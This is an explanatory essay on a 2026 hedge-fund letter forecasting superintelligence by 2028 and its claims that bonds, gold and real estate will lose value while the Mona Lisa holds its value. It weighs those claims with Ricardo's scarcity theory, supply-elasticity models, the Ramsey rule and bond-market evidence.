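# The Mona Lisa and real estate as long-term assets in Leopold Aschenbrenner's November 2026 investor letter

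## What the letter says about bonds, gold, real estate and the Mona Lisa

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests on the assumption that AI will transform the economy within a few years. On 24 November 2026 he sent the fund's investors a 167-page letter forecasting superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, for 2028. He also analyzed how that would affect companies, chipmakers and the assets in which people keep their savings. He concluded that long-term bonds, gold and real estate would do badly, while the Mona Lisa, which France owns and is not selling, would do well.

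People hold bonds, gold and buildings partly as stores of value, meaning they expect these assets to keep their purchasing power. The usual measure of this is the real return, which is an asset's yearly gain minus inflation. A bond that pays 4 percent while prices rise by 3 percent has a real return of about 1 percent. Aschenbrenner claims that the familiar stores of value will soon do very badly by this measure.

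### The fund and its losses

Aschenbrenner is young and fairly new to finance. Fortune (2025) reports that he worked at the philanthropy arm of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then at OpenAI, which fired him after about a year. His website lists an earlier job more relevant to the letter, researching long-run economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In June 2024 he published a book-length essay online, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, recounts that he extended the trends in computing power and algorithms in a straight line and arrived at AI that could do all of his own work by 2027. The fund followed later in 2024, with $225 million from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to Valyu (2026).

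At first the fund mostly bought the physical inputs of AI. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) read its public filings as a bet that electricity and computing power would be the bottleneck of the AI boom. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists the fund's returns as 67, 33 and 56 percent for the last three quarters of 2025, and 439 percent in 2026 before the crash.

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital when shares in memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by 30 percent in July. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet on further falls because they expected it to have to sell. When banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. On 30 July the trading firm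 Citadel bought roughly $16 billion of shares from the fund. Those shares soon rebounded by 15 to 29 percent, according to 虎嗅网. In August the US securities regulator sent subpoenas to four banks about the timing of trades, though it has accused nobody of wrongdoing.

The fund lost 67 percent in July alone and 65 percent over the third quarter. *AI investor loses $30B, warns 2027 could be the last 'normal year'* (Ramesh, 2026) puts the loss at $30 billion, while Varun puts it at about $35 billion. The fund's assets reportedly peaked at about $45 billion, and 67 percent of that is $30 billion. Investors who had been in the fund since January still came out ahead. A 439 percent gain turns a dollar into $5.39, and a 65 percent loss then cuts that to about $1.89, which agrees with the 88.5 percent gain for the year that Varun reports.

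The July episode has some bearing on the letter's advice. A buy-and-hold asset is one that an investor plans to keep for many years or decades without trading it. Whether the investor can do so depends on their debts as well as the asset, and in July the fund's debts forced it to sell positions it wanted to keep. Aschenbrenner has since given up short selling and borrowing from brokers, although the fund still holds options, according to 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026).

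### How the letter became public

Aschenbrenner wrote the letter only for his investors. According to 东方财富网's *AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (2026), a Chinese wire report, a stock analyst then posted it online. Within days, newspapers on several continents were listing its boldest predictions. *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Elon Musk first mocked the fund's name and, some hours later, wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that timing matters enormously on such a volatile curve.

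Everything below about the letter's contents comes from press reports, not the letter itself. The fullest accounts of the lines on real estate and the Mona Lisa are in Chinese and Spanish, so those lines are paraphrased. Only English wording that a journalist printed is in quotation marks.

### The forecast underneath

In the letter, gold, buildings and city land lose their value because machines become able, within a few years, to do a great deal of physical work very cheaply. The asset claims therefore depend on this timeline, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do a larger part.

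Aschenbrenner has evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for Tencent's technology desk, reproduces several of his figures. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, AI agents now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. OpenAI's research organisation runs about eight agent-days for each human workday, up from 0.7 in May 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

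From this Aschenbrenner concludes that algorithms are improving at two to three times their former pace and AI as a whole at 1.5 to 2 times. In his account, the effective computing power behind AI has grown about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of roughly three, or about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If hardware keeps its old pace while algorithms improve two to three times as fast, the average is 1.5 to 2 times the old pace.

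The dates come next, and 凤凰网 lists them:

- By June 2027 Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development.
- By November 2027 the share reaches 95 percent.
- At the end of 2027 automated AI researchers surpass human ones, and robotics has a breakthrough comparable to the arrival of ChatGPT.
- In 2028 comes what the headline of Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, renders in English as "full-on superintelligence".

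In this scheme, the acceleration extends to physical infrastructure from 2028. AI helps design chips and plan chip factories, and robots take over more of the work of building and maintaining data centres.

The dates are less well supported than the measurements. Aschenbrenner concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation forecast rather than fitting it to data, and the whole schedule follows from that curve. 虎嗅网 adds that much of the evidence consists of companies' reports about themselves, and that connections to the power grid and the time experiments take could hold the curve down. A more important gap for gold and buildings is that the measurements concern software and research. They show that AI is speeding up work done on computers, but a mine on an asteroid or a factory in a desert requires much more than that. The letter allows perhaps two to five years between superintelligence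 and the first of these projects.

Superintelligence could destroy $500 trillion of wealth, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026). According to 虎嗅网's summary of the letter, US non-financial companies are worth about $77 trillion, of which about $44 trillion reflects human skill and intellectual property that superintelligence would reprice. Losing all of that $44 trillion would account for less than a tenth of the total, so the rest would have to come from companies elsewhere and from assets that people think of as safe.

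The $500 trillion is a loss on assets people already own, and Aschenbrenner does not expect the world to become poorer. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026. But the press reports give no total for new wealth, so the size of the net gain he expects is uncertain.

He also has a personal stake in the forecast. Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding, and the investment has risen about 14.8-fold since early 2025. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has also just lost 65 percent in a quarter, which gives him a strong incentive to persuade his investors that the big gains are still to come. These interests are a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than his schedule, though they don't make the forecast wrong,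 and his connections may well give him a better view of the research than most investors have. He has no evident stake in the price of paintings, but the passage on assets helps his case indirectly, because shares in AI companies look more attractive if bonds, gold and property are all going to fail.

### From bonds to the Mona Lisa

The passage follows an imagined investor, addressed as "you", who moves from one safe-haven asset to the next. The only part that Landymore prints in English begins after the first loss: "With your long-duration bond portfolio wiped out, you park your wealth in gold". A long-duration bond promises fixed payments far into the future, and its price drops steeply when interest rates rise. It is not clear from the quotation why superintelligence would cause this loss.

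Investors traditionally turn to gold next, and here Aschenbrenner does give a reason for doubt. If AI speeds up technology so much that people can mine asteroids in the early 2030s, then "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse". Some coverage dropped the "if". RT en Español's *Oro, inmuebles y Nvidia* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, reports him as maintaining that asteroid mining will be under way by then, and Landymore's headline presents gold as soon to be worthless. Aschenbrenner may well believe that the condition will hold, but he wrote only that gold prices will collapse if it does.

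In 东方财富网's version of the letter, robots would remove the two things that make real estate such as a New York skyscraper expensive, the quality of its construction and its location. Teams of robot engineers would make it much cheaper to build an equivalent of even a magnificent building. As robots shift the centres of industry to deserts, to the oceans and perhaps eventually off the planet, cities would matter less to the economy and a city address would lose its premium.

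The reports differ somewhat on that second step. Landymore says the value of being close to other buildings and people is at risk because robots can build anything anywhere. In the Chinese and Spanish reports, cities decline because industry leaves them. These are separate claims. Factories could move to the desert while people still paid a great deal to live near one another, and being able to build a tower anywhere does not by itself bring people to live near it.

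Aschenbrenner calls the Mona Lisa perhaps the best buy-and-hold asset imaginable, and adds that, unfortunately, France is not selling it. His stated reason is that famous works of art would still fetch astonishing prices as historical artefacts, even in a world where robots can build skyscrapers. RT en Español gives a fuller rationale, that historical and cultural value is the one thing nobody can reproduce when nearly everything else is easy to copy, but this seems to be the journalist's explanation rather than Aschenbrenner's words.

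### How much of it is a joke

Part of the passage is plainly meant as a joke. It is structured like a comic routine, in which each asset the investor turns to for safety fails and the last one left is not for sale. The English text introduces the ruin of gold with "unfortunately", and the Spanish and Chinese versions both introduce the French refusal to sell with an equivalent word, so the repetition is probably Aschenbrenner's own. The ending is deliberately useless as investment advice, since none of his readers can buy the Mona Lisa. The fund itself has invested in Anthropic, memory chips and computing power.

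The claims before the punchline are more serious, but some are better supported than others. The gold claim has a proper argument, with a stated condition and a mechanism, which is that more metal lowers the price. The real estate argument has two parts that could hold or fail separately. The claim about bonds is asserted without argument in the quoted text. The reason given for the Mona Lisa is a single phrase, and neither the Chinese nor the Spanish report mentions a price or an expected real return for it, which a reader would want before ranking it above every other asset.

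Still, the joke works only if the reader accepts a general claim about scarcity that Aschenbrenner seems to mean seriously. In his telling, gold and buildings lose their value because machines can supply more of them, or of whatever made them desirable. The Mona Lisa is the most extreme case of scarcity because no machine can supply a second original by Leonardo.

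## When scarcity keeps a price high

The claim about scarcity has five premises. Aschenbrenner states some of them in the passages journalists have reported, and the reader has to infer the rest.

1. AI and robots make it very cheap to produce things. Aschenbrenner states this, for buildings and chip factories among others.
2. When producers can make more of something cheaply, its price falls toward the cost of making it. He states this for gold and implies it for buildings. The reader has to extend it to everything else and assume that producers compete.
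3. There are a few things that no machine can produce and for which buyers accept no substitute. He states this for famous works of art.
4. People will go on wanting those few things and will have the money to pay for them. He predicts astonishing prices for famous art, but the press accounts don't say who the buyers would be.
5. Nothing else keeps its value. The reader has to supply this entirely. Without it, the Mona Lisa is one good asset among many.

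According to 虎嗅网, the letter supports the first premise with results from the robotics benchmark RoboDojo, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 65 two months later, without special training. That is fast progress, but the benchmark runs in simulation, and 虎嗅网 comments that a whole industry lies between a simulated robot and a working one. The assumption about competition also matters, because a company that owned all the capable robots would have no reason to sell their output at cost.

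### Ricardo's two kinds of goods

The English economist David Ricardo made much the same distinction in 1817, in the first chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that scarcity alone sets the value of some goods, such as rare statues and pictures, scarce books and coins, and wines from grapes that grow only on one small patch of soil. No amount of labour can increase the quantity of these goods, so extra supply can never lower their price. Their value depends on "the varying wealth and inclinations of those who are desirous to possess them", not on the labour that originally went into them.

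Ricardo thought such goods were a very small part of everyday trade and set them aside. People can make more of most goods almost without limit if they are willing to do the work, and the value of those goods depends mainly on the labour needed to make them. When a producer finds a way to save labour, the good becomes cheaper relative to others. Aschenbrenner forecasts an extreme case, in which the human labour needed to make almost anything falls close to zero. Rare pictures would still get their value from scarcity, because no amount of labour can add to their number.

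In modern terms, a good is reproducible if producers can make more of it or if buyers accept a newly made substitute. Otherwise, it is non-reproducible.

A scarce good can lose much of its value if buyers accept a substitute. In 1917 the jeweller Cartier acquired its New York mansion for $100 and a necklace of natural pearls valued at $1 million. Cultured pearls, which farmers grow inside oysters, then reached the market in large numbers, and most buyers were content with them. The necklace sold in 1957 for less than a fifth of its old valuation. The Depression had also hurt pearl prices, but natural pearls had not become any easier to find. Famous paintings differ because buyers still insist on the original, however good the copy.

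The long-run price of a reproducible asset depends on its replacement cost, which is the cost of making an equivalent today. Few people will pay much more than that for an old one if they can soon get a new one that will do. What the owner originally spent makes no difference. A data centre that cost $1 billion loses value as soon as a builder can put up an equivalent for $300 million, even if it runs as well as on the day it opened.

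### A formula for the price

A small model makes the difference between the two kinds of goods exact. Suppose that at a price P buyers want the quantity

A · P^(−e)

where A is the size of demand and e measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. Producers supply

B · (P/c)^n

where B is the scale of supply, c is the replacement cost, and n is the elasticity of supply, meaning the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. The market settles where the two quantities are equal, so A · P^(−e) = B · (P/c)^n. Moving the powers of P to one side gives P^(e+n) = (A/B) · c^n, and therefore

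P = ((A/B) · c^n)^(1/(e+n))

In this example, A, B and c all equal 1, so the price starts at 1, and e is also 1. Demand then grows tenfold.

For the paintings of a dead artist, n = 0, so c^n equals 1 whatever the value of c. The cost of production drops out of the formula, as Ricardo said it should, and the price rises tenfold with demand. For a good that producers can easily make more of, let n = 4, and suppose robots have cut the replacement cost to a tenth. With the same tenfold growth in demand, the price becomes (10 × 0.1^4)^(1/5), or about a quarter of its original level.

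The table shows the results for other elasticities, with the same tenfold increase in demand and the same fall in cost. Price and quantity both start at 1.

| Elasticity of supply (n) | New price | New quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 100 |

In every row, buyers spend ten times as much as before. With a fixed supply, the extra spending only raises the price of the existing units. With an elasticity of 4, buyers get forty times as many units, so a unit owned from the start loses three quarters of its value.

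The middle rows weaken the premise that nothing else keeps its value. In this example, an asset holds its price at an elasticity of 1 and more than doubles in price at 0.5, so an asset that isn't unique can still do well if its supply responds slowly. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows what the elasticities for gold or office towers would be in a world of capable robots, so it is hard to say in advance which assets belong near the top of the table.

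A fall in an asset's price is not enough to show that it has failed as a store of value, because its price matters only relative to other prices. If robots cut the price of most consumer goods to a tenth, an asset that fell to a quarter of its old price would buy two and a half times as many of those goods as before. Its owner would be poorer only relative to people who owned something scarcer, and would have much less chance of outbidding them for a painting or anything else in fixed supply.

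### Scarcity needs buyers

Scarcity alone doesn't make something valuable. In the formula, the price goes to zero as A does, even when supply is fixed. A child's drawing is as unique as the Mona Lisa, and no machine can make a second original of either, but hardly anyone outside the child's family would pay for the drawing. Ricardo wrote that a useless commodity would have no exchange value however scarce it was.

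The case for the Mona Lisa depends on future buyers. Not Boring's *Scarce Assets*, an essay in an investor's newsletter, supplies the argument about demand that is missing from the reports of the letter. World output has slightly more than doubled since 2000, while the wealth of the hundred richest people has grown about eightfold, from $895 billion to $7.2 trillion, or more than fourfold after inflation. San Francisco still has only one major-league baseball team. The distribution of the gains matters as much as the total. Spread evenly over the world's population, the growth in output would come to about $12,000 a person, far too little for anyone to buy a team. If AI makes a small number of people enormously rich, they can bid against one another for the same few objects.

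The essay's best historical example is Joseph Duveen, who sold Old Master paintings to American millionaires in the early twentieth century. Cheap food from the United States had ruined the profits of European agriculture, forcing aristocrats to sell pictures they would otherwise have kept. This complicates the idea of a fixed supply, because more Rembrandts came up for sale even though no more existed. Buyers such as Henry Clay Frick and Andrew Mellon then reduced the supply for sale, because the pictures they bought ended up in museums. An AI boom that wiped out one group's bonds and property could also push their art onto the market.

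The essay's other example is weaker. In the fifteenth century Federico da Montefeltro, Duke of Urbino, kept printed books out of his library and employed thirty or forty scribes to write books by hand. Not Boring concludes that cheap printing made manuscripts more valuable. But the Duke's scribes were producing new manuscripts, so manuscripts were reproducible goods. They were expensive because copying by hand took so much labour. One duke's taste is also weak evidence about prices in general.

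Two of the Chinese accounts give a total for the new wealth that Aschenbrenner expects. 凤凰网 puts it at about $500 trillion, the same as the old wealth that superintelligence would destroy, and 虎嗅网 puts it slightly higher. 虎嗅网 interprets this as a transfer of wealth from companies with protected positions to whoever collects cash during the transition. If that is right, the total value of assets would hardly grow, even if output grew a great deal. Demand for famous paintings would then rise only if wealth became more concentrated or the new owners cared more about art than the old ones did.

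### Scarcity that lasts a few years

The elasticity of supply depends on how long producers have to respond. In Ricardo's fourth chapter, a sudden rise in demand lifts the price of a good above its usual level until high profits draw more capital into making it. The same formula applies before and after producers expand. Suppose demand for computing grows tenfold within a year, before anyone can build new factories. With n = 0.2 and the replacement cost unchanged, the price rises to about 6.8 times its original level. Some years later, with n = 4 and the replacement cost down to a tenth, the price is a quarter of its original level, so whether the asset was a good purchase depends on when the investor sold it.

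Aschenbrenner's own fund is mostly a bet on the first stage. It owns shares in memory-chip makers because, according to 凤凰网, he expects a memory shortage to hold back reasoning models and AI agents. He also estimates that the shares trade at only one to two times next year's earnings. If those earnings arrive and reach shareholders, an investor who pays that price gets the money back within two years, and the company's value in 2035 hardly matters. The share price can still swing sharply in the meantime. The fund bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won, and the price rose to 2.9 million before losing nearly two thirds of the gain.

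Computing capacity is the fund's other scarce good. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip used to rent for $1 to $2 an hour, and the letter puts short-term rents at more than $5. Aschenbrenner considers one H100 roughly equivalent to a human brain and thinks its rent should eventually reflect the value of the work it does, which would mean hundreds of dollars an hour. He also reports that SpaceX leases about 325,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or a little over $5 an hour per chip, and that it raised the price by about 60 percent in October. 虎嗅网 considers this lease some of the letter's most informative evidence for high rents during the shortage, but the lease isn't evidence that rents will stay high forever.

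Market prices are less favourable to Aschenbrenner. 凤凰网 cites a settlement price of $3.10 an hour for H100s on 25 November, from the data firm Ornn. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket priced the rent for December 2028, by which time he expects superintelligence to have arrived, at $2.16, about 30 percent lower. An ageing chip should get cheaper as better ones appear, so the lower price doesn't prove that traders expect computing as a whole to become plentiful. But they don't expect an H100 to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour.

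One of Aschenbrenner's valuation arguments, based on replacement cost, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his letter. He considers computing companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius cheap because the market values them at only 1 to 1.2 times the replacement cost of the capacity they already run or have under contract. Normally that would be reassuring, since a rival would have to spend about as much to build the same capacity. But the AI-designed chips and robot-built data centres he forecasts would make new capacity cheaper to build, which would lower the value of existing capacity.

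### Company value that rivals could copy

Aschenbrenner thinks most of the scarcity in today's stock market is temporary in the same way. He divides the roughly $77 trillion value of US non-financial companies into three parts:

| Part of company value | Trillions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assets | 28 | 36% |
| Intellectual property recorded in the accounts | 5 | 6% |
| Value on no balance sheet | 44 | 57% |

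The last part consists mainly of skilled staff, know-how and other advantages that competitors have found hard to copy. Investors pay heavily for these. By the letter's figures, S&P 500 companies trade at about 5.5 times the accounting value of their assets, up from one to two times for most of the 1930s to the 1980s. An advantage built on hiring the best people disappears if AI engineers are better than human ones, because any company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI engineer, while a talented person can work for only one employer at a time.

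Nvidia is his main example. The company's position depends on its engineers, its CUDA programming software, its circuits that move data between chips, and its agreements with suppliers, and he expects each of these to lose value. In the English text that Landymore quotes, Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years". The most direct evidence comes from Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told investors that Claude took three days to get Anthropic's software running on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The same job used to take dozens of engineers several months. However, Anthropic benefits if its suppliers have to compete, and the fund benefits if Anthropic does well.

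Aschenbrenner still expects Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than most analysts predict. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose advantage lies in its factories, could earn several times its market value before robots build better factories. He expects the advantage of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, to last years rather than decades. He expects more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 to end up worth little.

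The evidence that he wrote these claims is uneven. 黃 (2026), in *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家*, cautions that nobody has confirmed that the PDF circulating online is the letter the fund sent. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the letter, reported the claim about Nvidia. The claims about ASML, Microsoft and Apple come from the circulating PDF.

The calculation also leaves the $28 trillion of physical assets unchanged. If robots make factories and warehouses much cheaper to build, the existing ones become cheaper to replace. By the letter's own principle, part of that $28 trillion is at risk along with the $44 trillion.

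AI companies are a harder case for him. 凤凰网 reports the objection that if AI makes engineers and intellectual property cheap enough to ruin Nvidia, it should also let competitors catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers at 85 to 86 percent. The direct cost is therefore about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, so Anthropic's prices would drop a long way if they fell toward cost. The investor Gavin Baker, who liked the letter, made a similar point when he warned that all three of the fund's main bets depend on a few leading labs keeping their pricing power. Aschenbrenner responds by comparing the labs to makers of jet engines, which keep their pricing power, and the companies that build on their models to airlines, which don't.

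Manidis and Roberts (2026) disagree in *The Commanding Heights*, arguing that new AI models become commodities within months, so lasting wealth will go to those who control positions that machine intelligence has to pass through before anyone can use it. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes had never built a locomotive. If they are right, the fund's largest private investment is in a reproducible good. The controlling positions they describe would also be a form of lasting scarcity missing from the list of bonds, gold, buildings and paintings.

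### Supply chains and timing

ASML has become the test case for whether AI can copy physical industries as quickly as it can copy software. 金融界's *黄金房产不再避险？* (2026) quotes a semiconductor analyst, 朱坎, who thinks superintelligence will do best where checking an answer takes almost no time or effort. A program can run against thousands of tests in a few minutes, but a new mirror for a chip-printing machine has to be manufactured, installed and measured, and a mistake may take months to show up. He therefore expects ASML's lead to widen, and says nobody can create an industrial supply chain by writing prompts.

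ASML is the only company that makes commercial machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on advanced chips, and there is good evidence that these machines are hard to copy. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) count 5,100 suppliers, and more than 100,000 components in each machine. China has strong state support for copying the technology and can learn from the route ASML took, but they still use the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will make such machines on a commercial scale. They think a date in the 2020s would need strong justification.

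This forecast is about engineers in one country working under export controls. Superintelligence could shorten the schedule, because millions of AI engineers could work on every component at once. They would still have to wait for factories and physical tests, at least until robots sped those up too. ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in that estimate, but it also knows the machines better than anyone else.

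The objection weakens the letter's ranking of assets more than its long-run principle. If copying ASML takes until 2040, competitors can still reproduce its position eventually, but its owners have fourteen years to collect profits first. The same would be true of other assets whose supply depends on heavy machinery, lengthy permitting or slow experiments. An investor with a ten-year horizon would therefore have many options besides paintings.

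Elon Musk replied to the letter that timing matters enormously, and that applies here too. He isn't a neutral reader, because the letter, according to 金融界, attributes the high valuations of Tesla and SpaceX to his rare talent as a manager and predicts that AI will supply better managers in large numbers.

A simple example supports Aschenbrenner's point. Suppose a company earns the same amount each year until competitors copy it, and then earns nothing. Ignoring interest, an investor who pays two years' earnings for the shares doubles the money if the advantage lasts four years and loses half of it if the advantage lasts one. Several of the chip companies that Aschenbrenner expects to fail trade at 20 to 100 times earnings, according to 虎嗅网, so on the same assumptions their advantages would have to last for decades to repay a buyer. But someone who bet against those shares today could still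 lose heavily if profits rose for two more years first, as he expects Nvidia's sales to do. His fund lost a lot of money in July when it was forced out of a position shortly before the price recovered.

Timing matters less for an asset that competitors will never copy, because its owner doesn't have to sell before a particular date. But if the great fortunes that are supposed to bid for famous paintings appear in 2045 instead of 2030, an owner waits fifteen years longer for the same price and earns no income from the painting in the meantime.

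## Gold and long-term bonds

The letter's quoted line about bonds does not include a reason, but economic theory can supply one. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest, which lowers the price of existing bonds.

### How rising rates hurt a bond

A bond promises fixed payments on fixed dates. If investors can earn a yearly rate y elsewhere, a promise of F dollars in T years is worth today

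PV = F / (1 + y)^T

where PV is the present value, the sum that would grow to F by year T at that rate. At 4 percent, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $31. At 10 percent it is worth about $6. The borrower owes the same $100 in both cases, but at 10 percent a buyer can reach it by setting aside much less money. The length of the wait matters a great deal:

| Years until the $100 arrives | Value at 4% | Value at 10% | Value at 31% |
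|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $91 | $76 |
| 10 | $68 | $39 | $7 |
| 30 | $31 | $6 | $0.03 |

The last column looks absurd, but a textbook formula gives roughly that rate for an economy growing by 30 percent a year.

Most government bonds also pay interest every six months, so holders get some of their money early. Duration is the average wait for all the payments, weighted by their present values. It is also roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point. The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds to the end. Figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026) imply a duration of about 15 for the current 30-year US government bond, because its price rose by about 0.86 percent on 25 November when its yield fell by 0.058 of a percentage point.

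That rule works only for small changes in yields. A new 30-year bond paying 5.234 percent a year would lose about 45 percent of its price if yields rose to 10 percent, and about 83 percent if they rose to 31 percent. "Wiped out" is therefore too strong unless growth is explosive.

Even then, an investor who can hold the bonds to maturity still receives every promised dollar. The buying power of those dollars depends on inflation. Cheap robot labour would tend to lower prices unless central banks offset it, so a patient bondholder might fall behind only the owners of AI companies. An investor with debts may have to sell while the price is low, as Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell shares in July.

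The argument also doesn't extend to short-term debt. If rates jumped from 4 to 31 percent, a one-year bill would lose about a fifth of its value, but its owner could reinvest at 31 percent when it matured. If that were a real return, the money would double in purchasing power about every two and a half years. The growth that ruins long-term bonds would therefore make short-term ones an excellent investment, which counts against the idea that only unique objects keep their value.

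### From growth to interest rates

The textbook formula is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The letter θ (theta) stands for how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

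The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar saved. Suppose an extra dollar gives someone who consumes c a satisfaction of c^(−θ). If they save it, they get 1 + r dollars next year, when they will be consuming c(1 + g), and impatience divides the satisfaction by 1 + ρ. The two choices are equally good when

c^(−θ) = (1 + r) · (c(1 + g))^(−θ) / (1 + ρ)

This rearranges to 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, which for small rates is close to r = ρ + θg.

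*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applied the rule to AI. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. The paper defines the good version of transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above 30 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent gives a real rate of 31 percent. The bad version, in which AI kills everyone, also raises rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

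Even a short boom would cause most of the loss in present value. At a steady real rate of 2 percent, $100 of purchasing power in 30 years is worth about $55 today. If the real rate is instead 31 percent for the first ten years and 2 percent for the next twenty, it is worth about $4.50.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Uncertainty makes people save more, and the version of the formula that allows for this lowers r by half of θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the real rate is 2 points lower. Evidence also suggests that θ is below 1. Chow and colleagues compared changes in forecasters' growth expectations with changes in real rates, using data from up to 89 countries, and their estimates of θ averaged 0.53. At that value, 30 percent growth would give a real rate of about 17 percent, which would still be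 disastrous for long-term bonds. However, growth expectations never explained more than 27 percent of the variation in rates in their main comparisons, and none of those countries expected growth anywhere near 30 percent.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that "economic growth" can consist of different things. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a case where this matters. If growth keeps bringing new products that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay as valuable to a rich person as to a poor one, and people would go on saving. The same happens if people care mainly about how much they have relative to others.

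This argument is in tension with the case for the Mona Lisa, which assumes that very rich people will still badly want a few things that only one of them can have. If so, they have a reason to keep saving to outbid one another, which would hold interest rates down. Both claims can be partly true, but stronger competition for scarce objects weakens the case against bonds.

### What bond investors expect

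At the end of 2022, ten-year inflation-protected US bonds had a real yield of 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues calculated from the past relationship between yields and growth that this yield implied growth of about 2.6 percent a year over the following decade. In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating it.

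In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) have since examined bond yields around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign of faster growth. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

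Good news about AI has so far raised bond prices, which, taken at face value, weakens the letter's argument about bonds. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that better AI would make investors expect less growth, and bond prices may have risen for other reasons. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Another explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Kung's work, is that AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

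Another result suggests that it matters who gets the gains. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control but rose after releases of models anyone could download. Perhaps investors think freely available models will make more people richer. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the concentrated wealth that would raise the prices of famous paintings would also be relatively good for bonds.

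Long-term rates have risen in 2026. The nominal 30-year yield reached 5.664 percent on 5 October before falling to 5.234 percent on 25 November, still 0.59 percentage points higher than a year earlier. If investors expect inflation of 2.5 percent, the real yield is about 2.7 percent. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, that corresponds to average growth of about 1.7 percent a year for 30 years.

On the same assumptions, the letter's forecast would raise long-term yields by more than they have risen over the past year if everyone believed it. A single year of 30 percent growth at any point in the next 30 years, if everyone were sure it would happen, would raise the 30-year real yield by almost a full percentage point, and several such years would add several points. The smaller rise over the past year has ordinary explanations. According to Kitco's *Gold gains $54, silver jumps over 3% despite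 rising yields* (2026), persistent inflation had traders putting the chance of another Federal Reserve rate increase in December at about 91.5 percent. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not reached interest rates.

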